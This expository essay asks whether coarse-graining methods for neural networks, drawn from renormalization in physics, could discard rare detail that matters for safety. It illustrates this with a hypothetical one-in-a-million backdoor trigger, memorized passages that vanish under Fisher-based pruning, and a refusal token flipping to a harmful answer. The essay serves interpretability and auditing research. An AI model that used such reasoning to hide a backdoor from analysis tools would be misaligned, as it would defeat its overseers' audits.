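# Whether the detail discarded by coarse-graining a neural network can be the detail that matters for safety

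## What is coarse-graining, and why might it discard what matters for safety?

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a smaller one, by averaging over, merging or dropping some of its parts. A physicist who describes a gas by its pressure and temperature has replaced some 10²³ molecules with two numbers. Some researchers hope to understand neural networks in the same way, by finding a manageable set of quantities that govern what a network does and showing that the remaining detail makes no difference. The approach has served physics well, partly because physicists so often ask about bulk averages. Safety questions are often about exceptions, such as a model that behaves well on nearly every input and very badly on a few. The bad behavior may depend on details that hardly affect the average, and coarse-graining could discard them.

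### Blocks of spins

The textbook example of coarse-graining is a magnet, modeled as a square grid of atoms, each with a spin that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins tend to align, with a strength that physicists call the coupling, and heat disturbs the alignment. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing such a grid into small blocks, say two atoms by two, and using one variable to represent the average behavior of each block. A block with three spins up and one down gets the value 0.5. The new grid has a quarter as many variables as the old one.

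Four arrangements share the value 0.5, one for each corner where the down spin could be, and the coarse grid no longer distinguishes them. Whether that loss matters depends on the observable, the measurable quantity that the coarse description must preserve. The loss is harmless if the observable is the magnetization of the whole grid, which is the average of all its spins, because averaging the block values gives exactly the same result. But the block averages are usually not enough to determine the direction of one particular spin.

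Renormalization repeats the operation and tracks how the description changes with scale. Each round has two steps. The physicist first eliminates the finest detail, as above. Then comes rescaling, which means measuring distances in the new, larger spacing and re-expressing the variables and couplings to match, so that the coarse grid again looks like a magnet of the original kind, but with a different temperature and coupling. For some special values of the couplings a further round changes nothing, and physicists call such a set of values a fixed point. Near a fixed point the arithmetic is simple. Let g be a small deviation from it along a suitable direction, and let each round enlarge the spacing by a factor b. One round turns the deviation into

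g′ = bʸ g

and n rounds turn it into bⁿʸ g, where the exponent y belongs to the direction. If y is positive the deviation grows, and the direction is relevant. If y is negative the deviation shrinks, and the direction is irrelevant. If y is zero the direction is marginal, and only a finer calculation can settle what happens. With b = 2 and y = −1, an irrelevant deviation halves in every round and after ten rounds has about a thousandth of its original size.

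Temperature is relevant near the point where a magnet loses its magnetism. After enough rounds of coarse-graining, a magnet slightly too warm looks completely disordered, and one slightly too cool looks completely ordered. Most details of the forces between atoms are irrelevant, which is why very different materials obey the same laws near such a transition. "Irrelevant" is a technical term for a deviation that shrinks under coarse-graining. Some irrelevant variables, called dangerously irrelevant, still cannot be set to zero without getting a large-scale quantity wrong.

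### From magnets to neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. The weights then stay fixed, but each unit's output, called its activation, changes with the input to the network. A layer of 1,000 units therefore turns each input into 1,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

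Researchers who study the insides of networks look in this space for features, which are components, often directions, that represent something in the data, such as a topic or a person. They also look at the variance along a direction, which is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, measured along that direction. On typical data, activations barely move along a low-variance direction, so anyone who wants a shorter description will be tempted to drop it.

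Much of this research builds from the parts upward. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes its subject as the bottom-up study of features, neurons, layers and connections, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how networks work. One obstacle is the number of pathways from input to output. Ten layers of 1,000 units contain 10³⁰ routes that pass through one unit in each layer. The essay *Renormalization Redux* notes that these pathways also reinforce and cancel one another, and proposes using methods from field theory to study networks. Renormalization would discard the interactions that are too fine-grained to matter and keep the meaningful pathways.

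Another argument for coarse-graining, besides convenience, is that even a complete catalogue of neurons could leave a network's behavior unexplained. This follows the reasoning of the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which Ganguli (2026) recalls. The essay held that how large-scale properties emerge from many simple elements is as fundamental a problem as the elements themselves. Ganguli's example of such a property is the wetness of water.

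A magnet is an easy case, however, because its atoms are all alike. One reader of *Renormalization Redux* asked whether the method, given only chemical measurements from every small volume of a tiger's body, would find the cells and tissues or only the tiger's overall thermodynamics. The reply was an analogy with impure metals, where physicists can describe the few nearest impurities individually and treat the distant ones as statistical noise. The hope is to describe a network the same way, as a few discrete mechanisms on top of a smoothed background. This would preserve a hidden mechanism provided someone already knows to look near it.

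Forming blocks also requires knowing which neurons are neighbors, but the neurons in a layer have no natural order because shuffling them, together with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, found a way around this for a small network with 500 hidden neurons that learns addition modulo 97, which is clock arithmetic with 97 hours. They calculated the coupling between every pair of neurons, meaning how strongly the two interact in their effect on the training error. They then ordered the neurons so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close together, and merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks. They used the changes in the couplings to derive five exponents for the network's abrupt shift from memorizing its examples to generalizing. Direct measurements agreed with these exponents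 to within 1 to 10 percent.

That is a real prediction about trained networks, obtained by coarse-graining, but it concerns bulk quantities, such as the total size of the weights and how much it varies between training runs. Chen and colleagues condensed almost 125,000 pairwise couplings into two averages before calculating any exponent. Each block variable records only the mean size of its two neurons' weights, so it stays the same if one neuron's weights grow and its partner's shrink by the same amount. Such a change does not affect the total either, but it might alter the network's answer to a particular input.

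### The scale-aware agenda and the guarantee it seeks

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) set out a research program for making coarse descriptions of neural networks safe to rely on. They don't claim that networks strictly obey the physics of renormalization, but they want to borrow its questions: what the natural scale is, which components matter at that scale, and how much harm the neglected components can do. They argue that current tools aim for accurate reconstruction or human readability and offer no guarantee about what they miss.

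The program separates two kinds of coarse-graining. A network performs implicit renormalization by itself as it trains and runs. The program's main example is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. Noise wipes out textures and edges before the overall composition, so the noise level orders the contents of a picture from fine to coarse. A researcher performs explicit renormalization on the finished network with an analysis tool, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An SAE with a smaller dictionary may find a single feature for "scientist", which splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary is larger.

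Every explicit coarse-graining scheme needs a cutoff below which it ignores detail. Greenspan and colleagues want this cutoff to match the finest structure that the network has learned. As signs of where that structure lies, they cite sharp drops in the ranked strengths of a network's components and low-variance directions in its activations. They take these as signs that many directions are small fluctuations, irrelevant to a given task. Those same directions may still matter for a different task.

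What would make the cutoff trustworthy is a property the authors call separation of scales. Write the activations of a layer as h = c + f, where c is the part that the coarse description keeps and f is the part it discards, and let X be the chosen observable. The guarantee they seek is that

|X(c + f + δ) − X(c + f)| ≤ ε

for every change δ confined to the discarded subspace, with c held fixed. In words, whatever happens among the discarded details, the observable moves by at most ε. The authors expressly include changes that are improbable and potentially catastrophic. They also define separation of scales as the freedom of fine details to vary "within some range", so a complete statement has to say how large δ may be.

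If somebody proved this for a dangerous behavior, an auditor could examine the coarse features alone, because nothing in the remainder could produce the behavior beyond the stated tolerance. The authors would ideally like a strict bound on the effect of every discarded component, but they think a probabilistic statement about how the coarse and fine parts of a network vary together is reasonably achievable. That statement would be much weaker for safety purposes, since it can hold while large changes remain possible, so long as they are rare.

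Physicists can prove separation of scales in many theories of particles and in idealized models of materials, and they can sometimes confirm it by experiment elsewhere. They usually ensure it by keeping interactions local, which limits how far small fluctuations can reach. Neural networks have no agreed counterpart of distance. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions. For larger networks, they suggest disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and checking that the observables stay within tolerance. This test is worth running, but passing it gives assurance only for the disturbances and inputs tested.

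The authors name four ways in which a scheme can fail:

- It orders the network's components along the wrong scale, one that does not reflect the network's own hierarchy.
- It places the cutoff at the wrong resolution.
- Its notion of relevance does not match the level of detail that the computation needs.
- It meets a "dangerously irrelevant feature", which shrinks under coarse-graining although its fluctuations decide large-scale behavior.

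In each case, discarding the small components lowers performance or shifts an observable. Greenspan and colleagues therefore warn, in discussing the dangerously irrelevant feature, that one must choose observables that properly constrain the features. If the only observable is average performance, discarding a feature that matters on only a few inputs has no visible effect. They concede that some failures might reveal situations in which worst-case guarantees are impossible.

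The guarantee is still a proposal, and the paper does not establish it for any real network. The paper calls for a toy model in which researchers can study how features combine across scales, and for a general tool to extract such structure from real models, but it leaves both to future work. It also acknowledges that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models, and that bounds proved in idealized settings may weaken in messier ones.

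### A trigger that appears once in a million inputs

An invented example shows how much the form of the guarantee matters. Suppose a layer of a model has 1,000 coordinates, 999 of which have variance 1 on ordinary inputs. The last coordinate, z, equals 1 on one input in a million and 0 on all the others, and the model misbehaves exactly when z = 1. The input that sets z to 1 is called a trigger. Somebody may have planted it, in which case the hidden behavior is a backdoor, or it may have arisen by accident in training.

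The variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p). For z this is about 10⁻⁶, while each of the other coordinates has variance 1, so z accounts for roughly a billionth of the layer's total variance. Any scheme that ranks coordinates by variance puts z last. A researcher who replaces z with its mean introduces almost no error on average. In the resulting description the model never misbehaves, which is correct for 999,999 of every million inputs.

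Variance is misleading here because it doesn't distinguish small changes from rare ones. A coordinate that moves up or down by 0.001 on every input also has variance 10⁻⁶, and may well be noise. But when z switches on, it moves by 1, which is 1,000 times its standard deviation and as large as the typical swing of its neighbors.

A widely used model can easily receive a billion queries. If one query in a million triggers a failure, that means about 1,000 failures, even if nobody intends any harm. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure with every query. The trigger's rarity in ordinary traffic doesn't limit the attacker, and it makes the trigger harder for anyone else to find.

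Dropping z is dangerous when the researcher drops it only from the description, because the model that people use still contains it. Deleting z from the running model would remove the misbehavior.

Now let the observable X be 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 when it does not. Averaged over ordinary inputs, leaving out z changes X by one part in a million, so a guarantee with ε = 10⁻⁶ holds. In the worst case, X changes from 0 to 1, so no guarantee with ε below 1 can hold. The result also depends on how large δ is allowed to be. If a researcher starts from inputs where z = 0 and varies z by up to ten standard deviations, z changes by at most 0.01, the model never misbehaves, and the bound appears to hold perfectly. If the range extends to 1, the bound fails, which shows that the description must include z. But the researcher would discover this only after choosing this misbehavior as an observable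 and having a reason to try z = 1. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary inputs has only about a 1% chance of including an input where z = 1.

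## How do current schemes decide which detail is irrelevant?

To apply a cutoff, a coarse-graining scheme needs a number that ranks the parts of a description. In a magnet that number is distance, but for neural networks researchers use statistical substitutes, mainly variance, kernel eigenvalues, Fisher information and mutual information.

### Variance and kernel eigenvalues

Principal components analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data, ranks directions by variance. An analyst records a layer's activations on a sample of inputs and computes their covariance matrix C, which shows how each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of C are directions vₖ that satisfy C vₖ = λₖ vₖ, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along vₖ. With the N eigenvalues in descending order, the first K directions explain the fraction

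(λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N)

of the total variance. The analyst picks K and projects the remaining directions away. The mean squared error of this projection is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

PCA is closely related to renormalization in physics. In a system that is the same everywhere, the principal components are waves, and the shortest waves usually have the smallest eigenvalues. A common way to renormalize is to remove these short waves, and *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) explains that this amounts to keeping the first K principal components. The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) credits Bradde and Bialek with extending the idea, in 2017, to systems without any spatial layout. *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025) describes a version that halves the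 number of retained directions in each round. Unless the system looks alike at every scale, the distribution of the coarse variables moves toward a bell curve, even if it started far from one. A trigger coordinate is nearly always 0 and occasionally large, so its distribution is very different from a bell curve. Coarse-graining erases this difference, which might have revealed the trigger.

One possible fix is to rescale every coordinate to unit variance first, as *A physically inspired approach to coarse-graining transcriptomes reveals the dynamics of aging* does with measurements of gene activity. A rare trigger would then count as much as any other single coordinate, but so would a coordinate that carries only faint noise. Groups of coordinates that move together would rank highest, so a lone trigger would still not reach the top.

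Kernel eigenvalues are more closely tied to what a network can learn. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, study an idealized network with infinitely many units per layer. While its weights are still random, its outputs on two inputs x and x′ have a covariance K(x, x′), called the kernel. The kernel has eigenfunctions φₖ, which are patterns over the whole space of inputs:

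∫ K(x, x′) φₖ(x) p_data(x) dx = λₖ φₖ(x′)

Here p_data is the distribution of the training data. The function that the network should learn is a sum of these patterns with coefficients yₖ. If the training set has η examples on average and the noise in their labels has variance σ², then in the simplest limit the trained network's average coefficient is

f̄ₖ = yₖ · λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/η)

The ratio σ²/η therefore acts as a threshold. If it equals 10⁻⁴, the network learns 99 percent of a pattern with eigenvalue 10⁻² and only 1 percent of a pattern with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶. More data or less noise lowers the threshold.

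Howard and colleagues average over the unlearnable patterns rather than simply deleting them, and include their effect in the noise level σ² that applies to the rest. The basic calculation assumes the patterns are Gaussian, which is badly wrong for a pattern confined to a few rare inputs. When they allow for non-Gaussian patterns, the effective noise level depends on the input.

### Fisher information and mutual information

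Fisher information ranks a model's parameters by how strongly its predictions respond to them. For a model that gives output y the probability p(y|θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the Fisher matrix has the entries

Iᵢⱼ = E[ (∂ ln p(y|θ)/∂θᵢ) · (∂ ln p(y|θ)/∂θⱼ) ]

*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) replaces physical distance with how easily data could distinguish a model's predictions before and after a change to its parameters. A standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which for a small change δ is approximately ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ, where I is the Fisher information matrix. The paper's simplest scheme removes every parameter whose diagonal entry Iᵢᵢ is at or below a cutoff Λ.

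They tested it on an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels into 20 numbers and whose decoder reconstructs them. The encoder has 15,680 weights, and the reconstructions stayed good after more than half of these were removed. The Fisher values had a wide gap near Λ = 0.1. The loss hardly changed up to that point and climbed quickly beyond it. A gap like this is a strong sign that the cutoff is in a natural place, but the loss that confirmed it was an average over digits.

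Berman and colleagues treat two models as practically equivalent if telling them apart would take more data, or more precise data, than anyone can collect. This criterion is reasonable for a physicist whose accelerator reaches only a certain energy, but it is less reassuring when an attacker knows which input to try, because a single query may then tell the models apart.

Mutual information brings back a notion of distance. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, take a small region V of a physical system and a distant environment E, with a buffer between them. They look for a short summary H of the region that maximizes

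I(H; E) = Σ P(H, E) log [ P(H, E) / (P(H) P(E)) ]

which measures how much H reveals about E. Working only from sampled configurations of a magnet, their algorithm arrived at Kadanoff's blocks and placed the critical temperature to within 1 percent. They also tested it on a grid covered with dimers, which are links that join neighboring points in pairs. To this they added pairs of tightly coupled spins, which formed a conspicuous pattern but had no influence beyond the pair. The algorithm gave these spins zero weight. By its own definition that was correct, since they don't help to predict anything far away.

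In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) penalize the size of the summary H of V. They minimize I(V; H) − β I(H; E), where a larger β gives more weight to information about the environment E. For physical systems with short-range interactions, they showed that the best summary under strong compression depends only on the most relevant quantity in the renormalization sense. Below a critical β, the best summary keeps nothing. It includes each further feature only when the information that feature adds about E, multiplied by β, outweighs the increase in the summary's size.

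Rare events can carry very little mutual information, because a variable's mutual information with anything else cannot exceed its own entropy. A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" once in a million cases has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Gordon and colleagues stress that features are relevant only relative to a task. In their formula, the choice of E defines the task, and E is the distant part of the same typical sample.

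| Measure | What it discards | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Directions along which activations vary little | Activations on sampled inputs |
| Kernel eigenvalue | Patterns with λₖ far below σ²/η | The training distribution |
| Fisher information | Parameters with Iᵢᵢ ≤ Λ | Sampled inputs and the model's own predicted outputs |
| Mutual information | Local detail that does not help predict a distant region | Typical configurations of the system |

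### What a small average leaves open

All four measures average over typical cases. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* describes a side effect of this averaging for a matrix closely related to Fisher information. The matrix is a sum of one matrix per data point, so a weight that belongs to one mechanism when the input is a handwritten 3 and to another when it is an 8 appears to belong to both. The post suggests clustering the inputs first and computing a separate matrix for each cluster. This could reveal mechanisms that serve a small but recognizable group of inputs, but not a mechanism whose trigger is missing from the data.

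How far averaging shrinks a rare effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that dropping some part of the description changes the loss by at most B, and only on a set A of inputs with total probability p. Writing Δ(x) for the change on input x, which is zero outside A,

E|Δ| = p · E[ |Δ| given that x is in A ] ≤ pB

Suppose removing a part of a network raises the loss by B on a fraction p of inputs and has no effect on the rest. The average loss then rises by pB, so any scheme that drops parts by their average effect on the loss, with a cutoff above pB, will drop the part. In a language model, a loss increase of 10 on a token (a word or piece of a word) means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. If that happens on one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.00001.

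Now suppose an analyst has measured a small average error and wants to know what it excludes. Markov's inequality gives the answer. If an error e(x) is never negative and has mean ε, then

P( e(x) ≥ a ) ≤ ε/a

because a larger share of inputs with errors of at least a would push the mean above ε. With ε = 0.00001, at most one input in 100,000 has an error of 1 or more. This is a useful guarantee against common failures. It sets no ceiling on the error itself, since an error of 1,000 on one input in 100 million produces the same mean. Nor can anyone tighten the inequality without knowing more about the errors: an error of exactly a on a share ε/a of the inputs, and zero on the others, meets it with equality.

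The mean error rules out errors of size a on every input of concern only if it is smaller than a times the probability of the least likely of those inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Even if all of them were equally likely, the mean error would have to be below 10⁻⁹⁴ a, and no estimate from random samples could establish that.

### The network's cutoff and the analyst's cutoff

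Greenspan and colleagues distinguish a network's implicit cutoff, which reflects the finite resources it was trained with, from the explicit cutoff of an analysis tool. A defender of coarse-graining can argue that if the tool resolves everything the network learned to resolve, it drops only details the network never learned, and these cannot be a learned backdoor. The danger is in details between the two cutoffs, which the network has learned but the tool discards.

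This narrows the problem, but an unlearned pattern can still affect the output. In the idealized network of Howard and colleagues, the coefficient of such a pattern keeps roughly the variance λₖ it had before training, so the pattern's contribution to the output is left over from the random starting weights. That contribution is tiny when averaged over the data. But if the pattern is confined to inputs of total probability p, the variance of its contribution on those inputs is about λₖ/p, which need not be small. The resulting behavior could do harm, though it would be an accident rather than a backdoor.

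The same model gives an idea of how wide the gap is. Suppose the network treats all inputs in the rare set A as alike and as unrelated to everything else, with kernel value κ between any two of them. The pattern that separates A from the rest then has the eigenvalue λ = κp. Putting this into the formula for the learned share gives

κp / (κp + σ²/η) = κn / (κn + σ²), where n = pη

and n is the expected number of training examples from A. What the network learns depends on this number, whereas the analyst's average depends on p, the share of the data that those examples make up. If κ equals σ², 99 examples are enough for the network to learn 99 percent of the pattern, whether the training set has ten thousand examples or ten billion. In the larger set p is about 10⁻⁸, far too small for an average to register. In this model, at least, the gap widens as training sets grow.

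Real networks also learn patterns that average measures rank near the bottom. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested passages that the language model OLMo-2 7B had memorized. Given the first 64 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9 percent of cases. The researchers estimated Fisher information over about 20 million tokens of training text and split some of the weight matrices in three layers into components. They kept only the components with the most Fisher information, which together carried 60 percent of the total. Exact recitation fell to 3.4 percent, while scores on tests of logical reasoning stayed between 95 and 106 percent of their original level.

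The losses in other abilities were in between. Recall of facts without a source to consult dropped to between 74 and 86 percent of its original level, with the largest drops for the rarest kinds of fact. Accuracy fell by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities. In one arithmetic problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's correct working word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

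Memorized passages rank low for the reason the pB bound suggests. Each passage is sharp on its own, meaning that a slight change to the weights it relies on ruins the model's recall of it. But different passages rely on different directions in weight space, and a direction that matters for one example in a million keeps only a millionth of its sharpness when averaged over all examples. Directions that many inputs share stay moderately sharp after averaging.

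Removing rare patterns can even improve average performance. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a tenth of the labels were random, so the network could learn those labels only by memorizing them. Their edit cut its recall of the false labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Someone who measured only accuracy on new images would conclude that the discarded components were noise.

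The language model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which corresponds to an average loss increase of 0.18 per token. By the pB bound, a scheme that tolerates an increase of that size could remove a part even if doing so raised the loss by 10 on nearly 2 percent of all tokens.

Memorized text is an imperfect stand-in for a backdoor because each passage needs its own stored detail, while a backdoor can be a single rule that applies to any input containing the trigger. A backdoor may also use components that ordinary inputs need, in which case some of its components would rank higher. The experiment shows that some behavior falls in the gap between the cutoffs, but not how often backdoors do. Merullo and colleagues removed the components from the model itself. An analyst who removed them only from a description of the model would predict that the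 model recites about 3 percent of the passages, when the intact model recites nearly all of them.

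## Can a variable be irrelevant in the physicist's sense and still decide the outcome?

Physicists judge a variable by how it changes under repeated coarse-graining, rather than by its average effect on a sample of data. This test seems safer because a variable that halves in every round usually has no influence left at large scales. The exceptions, which shrink but still affect large-scale behavior, are called dangerously irrelevant variables. Michael Fisher explained them in a 1982 lecture course.

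The standard example is a magnet in more than four dimensions. No laboratory has one, but theorists can vary the number of dimensions, d, in their equations. Above four dimensions, fluctuations are so weak that a simple theory gives the correct exponents, so a mistake in the coarse-graining is easy to spot. The threshold is lower for magnets with long-range forces, and Kenna and Berche (2024) note in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* that experiments may be able to study such magnets.

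### A magnet above four dimensions

The simple theory, due to Lev Landau, starts from the free energy, the quantity that a system in equilibrium minimizes. Near the transition it depends on the magnetization m as

f = ½tm² + um⁴

Here t measures the temperature relative to the critical one and is negative below it, and u is a positive coupling. When t is negative, the first term favors a large magnetization and the second holds it back. The slope of f, which is tm + 4um³, vanishes at

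m = √(−t/4u)

With t = −0.01, this gives m = 0.05 for u = 1 and m = 0.5 for u = 0.01. As u approaches zero, the magnetization grows without limit, and at u = 0 the free energy has no minimum.

Under coarse-graining, u shrinks. Kenna and Berche count powers of length to find that a round that enlarges the spacing by a factor b multiplies t by b² and u by b^(4−d). In five dimensions, doubling the spacing therefore quadruples t and halves u. The magnetization before and after the round obeys

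m(t, u) = b^(−3/2) · m(b²t, u/b)

Now choose b so that b²|t| = 1. The equation becomes

m(t, u) = |t|^(3/4) · m(−1, u√|t|)

Close to the transition, |t| is tiny, so the second argument on the right is almost zero. Replacing it with zero would turn the last factor into a constant and make m vary as |t|^(3/4). The exponent of |t| is called β. Dropping u gives β = (d − 2)/4 in d dimensions, which is 3/4 in five dimensions, whereas Landau's formula gives 1/2 in any dimension.

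The last factor can't be treated as a constant, because Landau's formula gives m(−1, z) = 1/(2√z), which grows without limit as z approaches zero. Inserting z = u√|t| restores the correct result, √(|t|/4u). For example, if u = 1, moving from t = −0.01 to t = −0.0001 reduces the coarse-grained value of u from 0.1 to 0.01 and the magnetization from 0.05 to 0.005, a factor of 10. Ignoring u in that factor would predict a drop by a factor of about 32.

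### Which quantities are affected

The same variable is dangerous for some observables but not for others. The table gives exponents for five dimensions, from the general formulas in Kenna and Berche.

| Quantity | Exponent without u | Correct exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetization below the critical temperature (β) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Magnetization in a weak field at the critical temperature (1/δ) | 3/7 | 1/3 |
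| Specific heat (α) | −1/2 | 0 |
| Susceptibility, the response to a weak field (γ) | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation length, the distance over which spins vary together (ν) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The susceptibility is unaffected because u cancels out of it. Below the critical temperature it equals 1/(t + 12um²), and substituting m² = −t/4u leaves 1/(−2t). According to the review *Quantum phase transitions in electronic systems*, general arguments usually cannot settle whether an irrelevant variable is dangerous for a given observable, so physicists have to do the explicit calculation.

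Dropping u also leads to a false relation between the exponents, called hyperscaling:

dν = 2 − α

The relation dν = 2 − α comes from treating a block as wide as the correlation length ξ as a single unit that contributes a fixed amount of free energy. The free energy per unit volume is then proportional to ξ^(−d). Since ξ grows as |t|^(−ν) and the free energy varies as |t|^(2−α), the relation follows. In five dimensions, however, the correct exponents make the left side 5/2 and the right side 2. The relation fails because the free energy per block is not fixed. The minimum of Landau's free energy is −t²/16u, which has u in the denominator, and its magnitude per block grows tenfold between t = −0.01 and t = −0.0001. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* recounts that this failure has been proved for magnets of this type above four dimensions.

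Fisher's correction fixed the exponents of the magnetization and the specific heat but did not change that of the correlation length, which was already right. Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, describe why this was incomplete for magnets of finite size. In the early 1980s Édouard Brézin calculated that in a five-dimensional magnet of side L, with opposite faces joined, the correlation length at the transition grows as L^(5/4), so doubling the side multiplies the correlation length by about 2.4. In 1985 Kurt Binder and three coauthors nevertheless assumed that the correlation length could not outgrow the magnet, and that belief persisted until recently even though simulations had confirmed Brézin's result. Langheld, Koziol and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling at quantum phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, found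 that dangerous irrelevant variables also affect the correlation length in a chain of quantum spins. Both groups use a generalized form of hyperscaling that also holds above the threshold. So even for the best-known dangerous variable in physics, specialists were wrong for decades about which observables it affects.

### Random fields and preferred directions

Temperature can be the dangerous variable. In the random-field Ising model, each atom of a magnet is subject to its own fixed field, which varies randomly from atom to atom. At the transition these fields outweigh the effects of heat, and coarse-graining drives the temperature toward zero. *Theory of the Random Field Ising Model* gives the temperature an exponent of −θ. In three dimensions θ is about 1.5, so each doubling of the spacing cuts the temperature to roughly a third.

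Relative to the temperature, the free energy contributed by a block as wide as the correlation length ξ now grows as ξ^θ instead of staying fixed. This changes hyperscaling to 2 − α = (d − θ)ν, the form given in *Non-Perturbative Functional Renormalization Group for Random Field Models and Related Disordered Systems* (2007). *Numerical study of the random field Ising model at zero and positive temperature* lists the accepted values of ν, which run from 1.1 to 1.4. For these values, the modified relation puts α between −0.1 and 0.35, while the ordinary one would put it between −2.2 and −1.3. Physicists can still compute many properties of the transition at exactly zero temperature, but to relate the exponents correctly they need to know how fast the temperature shrinks, and a description that deleted the temperature would lose that rate.

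The third example, the XY model, concerns a choice between outcomes. Each spin in the model is an arrow that can point anywhere in a plane. A weak extra term, called a clock anisotropy, favors q evenly spaced directions, like the hours on a clock face. In three dimensions, this term is relevant at the transition for q = 3 and irrelevant for q = 4 or more, according to *Transitions to valence-bond solid order in a honeycomb lattice antiferromagnet* (2015). Hove and Sudbø grouped the spins into blocks at the critical temperature and found that, for q of at least 5, the preference for particular directions faded as the blocks grew.

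Below the critical temperature the arrows line up, and the weak term decides where they point. *Emergence of U(1) symmetry in the 3D XY model with Zq anisotropy* (2007) estimates its total energy in a magnet of side L as

κ ≈ h ξ^(3−Δ) · (L/ξ)³

where h is the strength of the anisotropy and Δ, which is greater than 3, is its scaling dimension. The first factor is the energy in one block of width ξ, and it shrinks as ξ grows. The second is the number of blocks. All of them favor the same directions, so their energies add up. Take the illustrative values h = 0.1, Δ = 4 and ξ = 10, with energies in units of the thermal energy. One block contributes 0.01, too little to matter. A magnet ten times as wide contains 1,000 blocks with a combined energy of 10, enough to hold the arrows near a favored direction.

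The anisotropy also introduces a second length, the thickness of the walls between regions that have settled on different directions. *Quantum criticality with two length scales* (2016) studies a clock model in which this thickness grows near the transition with an exponent of about 1.44, compared with 0.67 for the correlation length. Moving ten times closer to the transition makes the correlation length about 5 times as large and the walls about 28 times as thick. A description without the anisotropy would have no such walls.

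### Two meanings of the term

In the magnet above four dimensions, u keeps shrinking but still matters because of how the magnetization depends on it. Some physicists use "dangerously irrelevant" in a different sense, for a variable that shrinks at first and grows later. Gukov (2015), in *Counting RG flows*, applies the term to variables that are irrelevant at the fixed point where a flow begins and relevant at the one where it ends. The number of relevant directions normally falls along a flow, but enough of these variables can make it rise. *Chiral Rings, Singularity Theory and Electric-Magnetic Duality* uses the same definition and warns that ignoring such a variable gives incorrect results.

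Checking for the first sense requires knowing how the observable behaves when the variable is very small, while checking for the second requires following the flow to its end. A variable that halves in each of five rounds falls to a thirty-second of its original size, but if it then doubles in each of the next ten, it finishes 32 times larger than it began. The clock anisotropy fits both senses, since it shrinks at the critical point and dominates in the ordered magnet. Greenspan and colleagues also use both when they warn of dangerously irrelevant features in networks. A network could produce the second kind if its later layers amplified a component that is small in an early layer.

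### Why a small variable can have a large effect

Whether a variable u shrinks under coarse-graining doesn't depend on the observable, but the error from dropping u does. Suppose an observable X is close to X(0) + au when u is small, where a is a constant. The error then shrinks in proportion to u. Physicists call this dependence analytic, meaning that X has an expansion in whole, non-negative powers of u. This is the usual case, and it justifies ignoring most irrelevant variables. The magnetization contains u^(−1/2), which has no such expansion around zero, so setting u to zero is not a good approximation however small u becomes.

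Testing with small disturbances can miss this. At t = −0.01, lowering u from 1 to 0.995 raises the magnetization by about 0.0001. Lowering u by the same amount, from 0.01 to 0.005, raises the magnetization from 0.5 to 0.71, an increase more than 1,600 times as large. A tolerance measured at u = 1 would therefore be badly wrong at u = 0.01.

Neural networks also have sharp dependences. Suppose a language model always outputs the token with the highest score, and at some point a token that begins a refusal scores 5.001 while one that begins a harmful answer scores 5.000. If a component contributes 0.002 to the refusal token's score, removing it makes the model comply, even though each token's probability changes by only 0.0005 if these are the only candidates. Whether the component is dangerous therefore depends on whether the observable is the chosen token or the probabilities, which vary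 smoothly with the component.

The magnet example shows that a variable may still matter even as it shrinks under coarse-graining, but not that backdoors are dangerously irrelevant in Fisher's sense. The coupling u affects every sample of the magnet and changes a bulk average, whereas a backdoor's rare trigger leaves the average almost untouched. Backdoors are therefore closer to the problem of rare regions in a material.

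### What physicists need to know to keep the right variables

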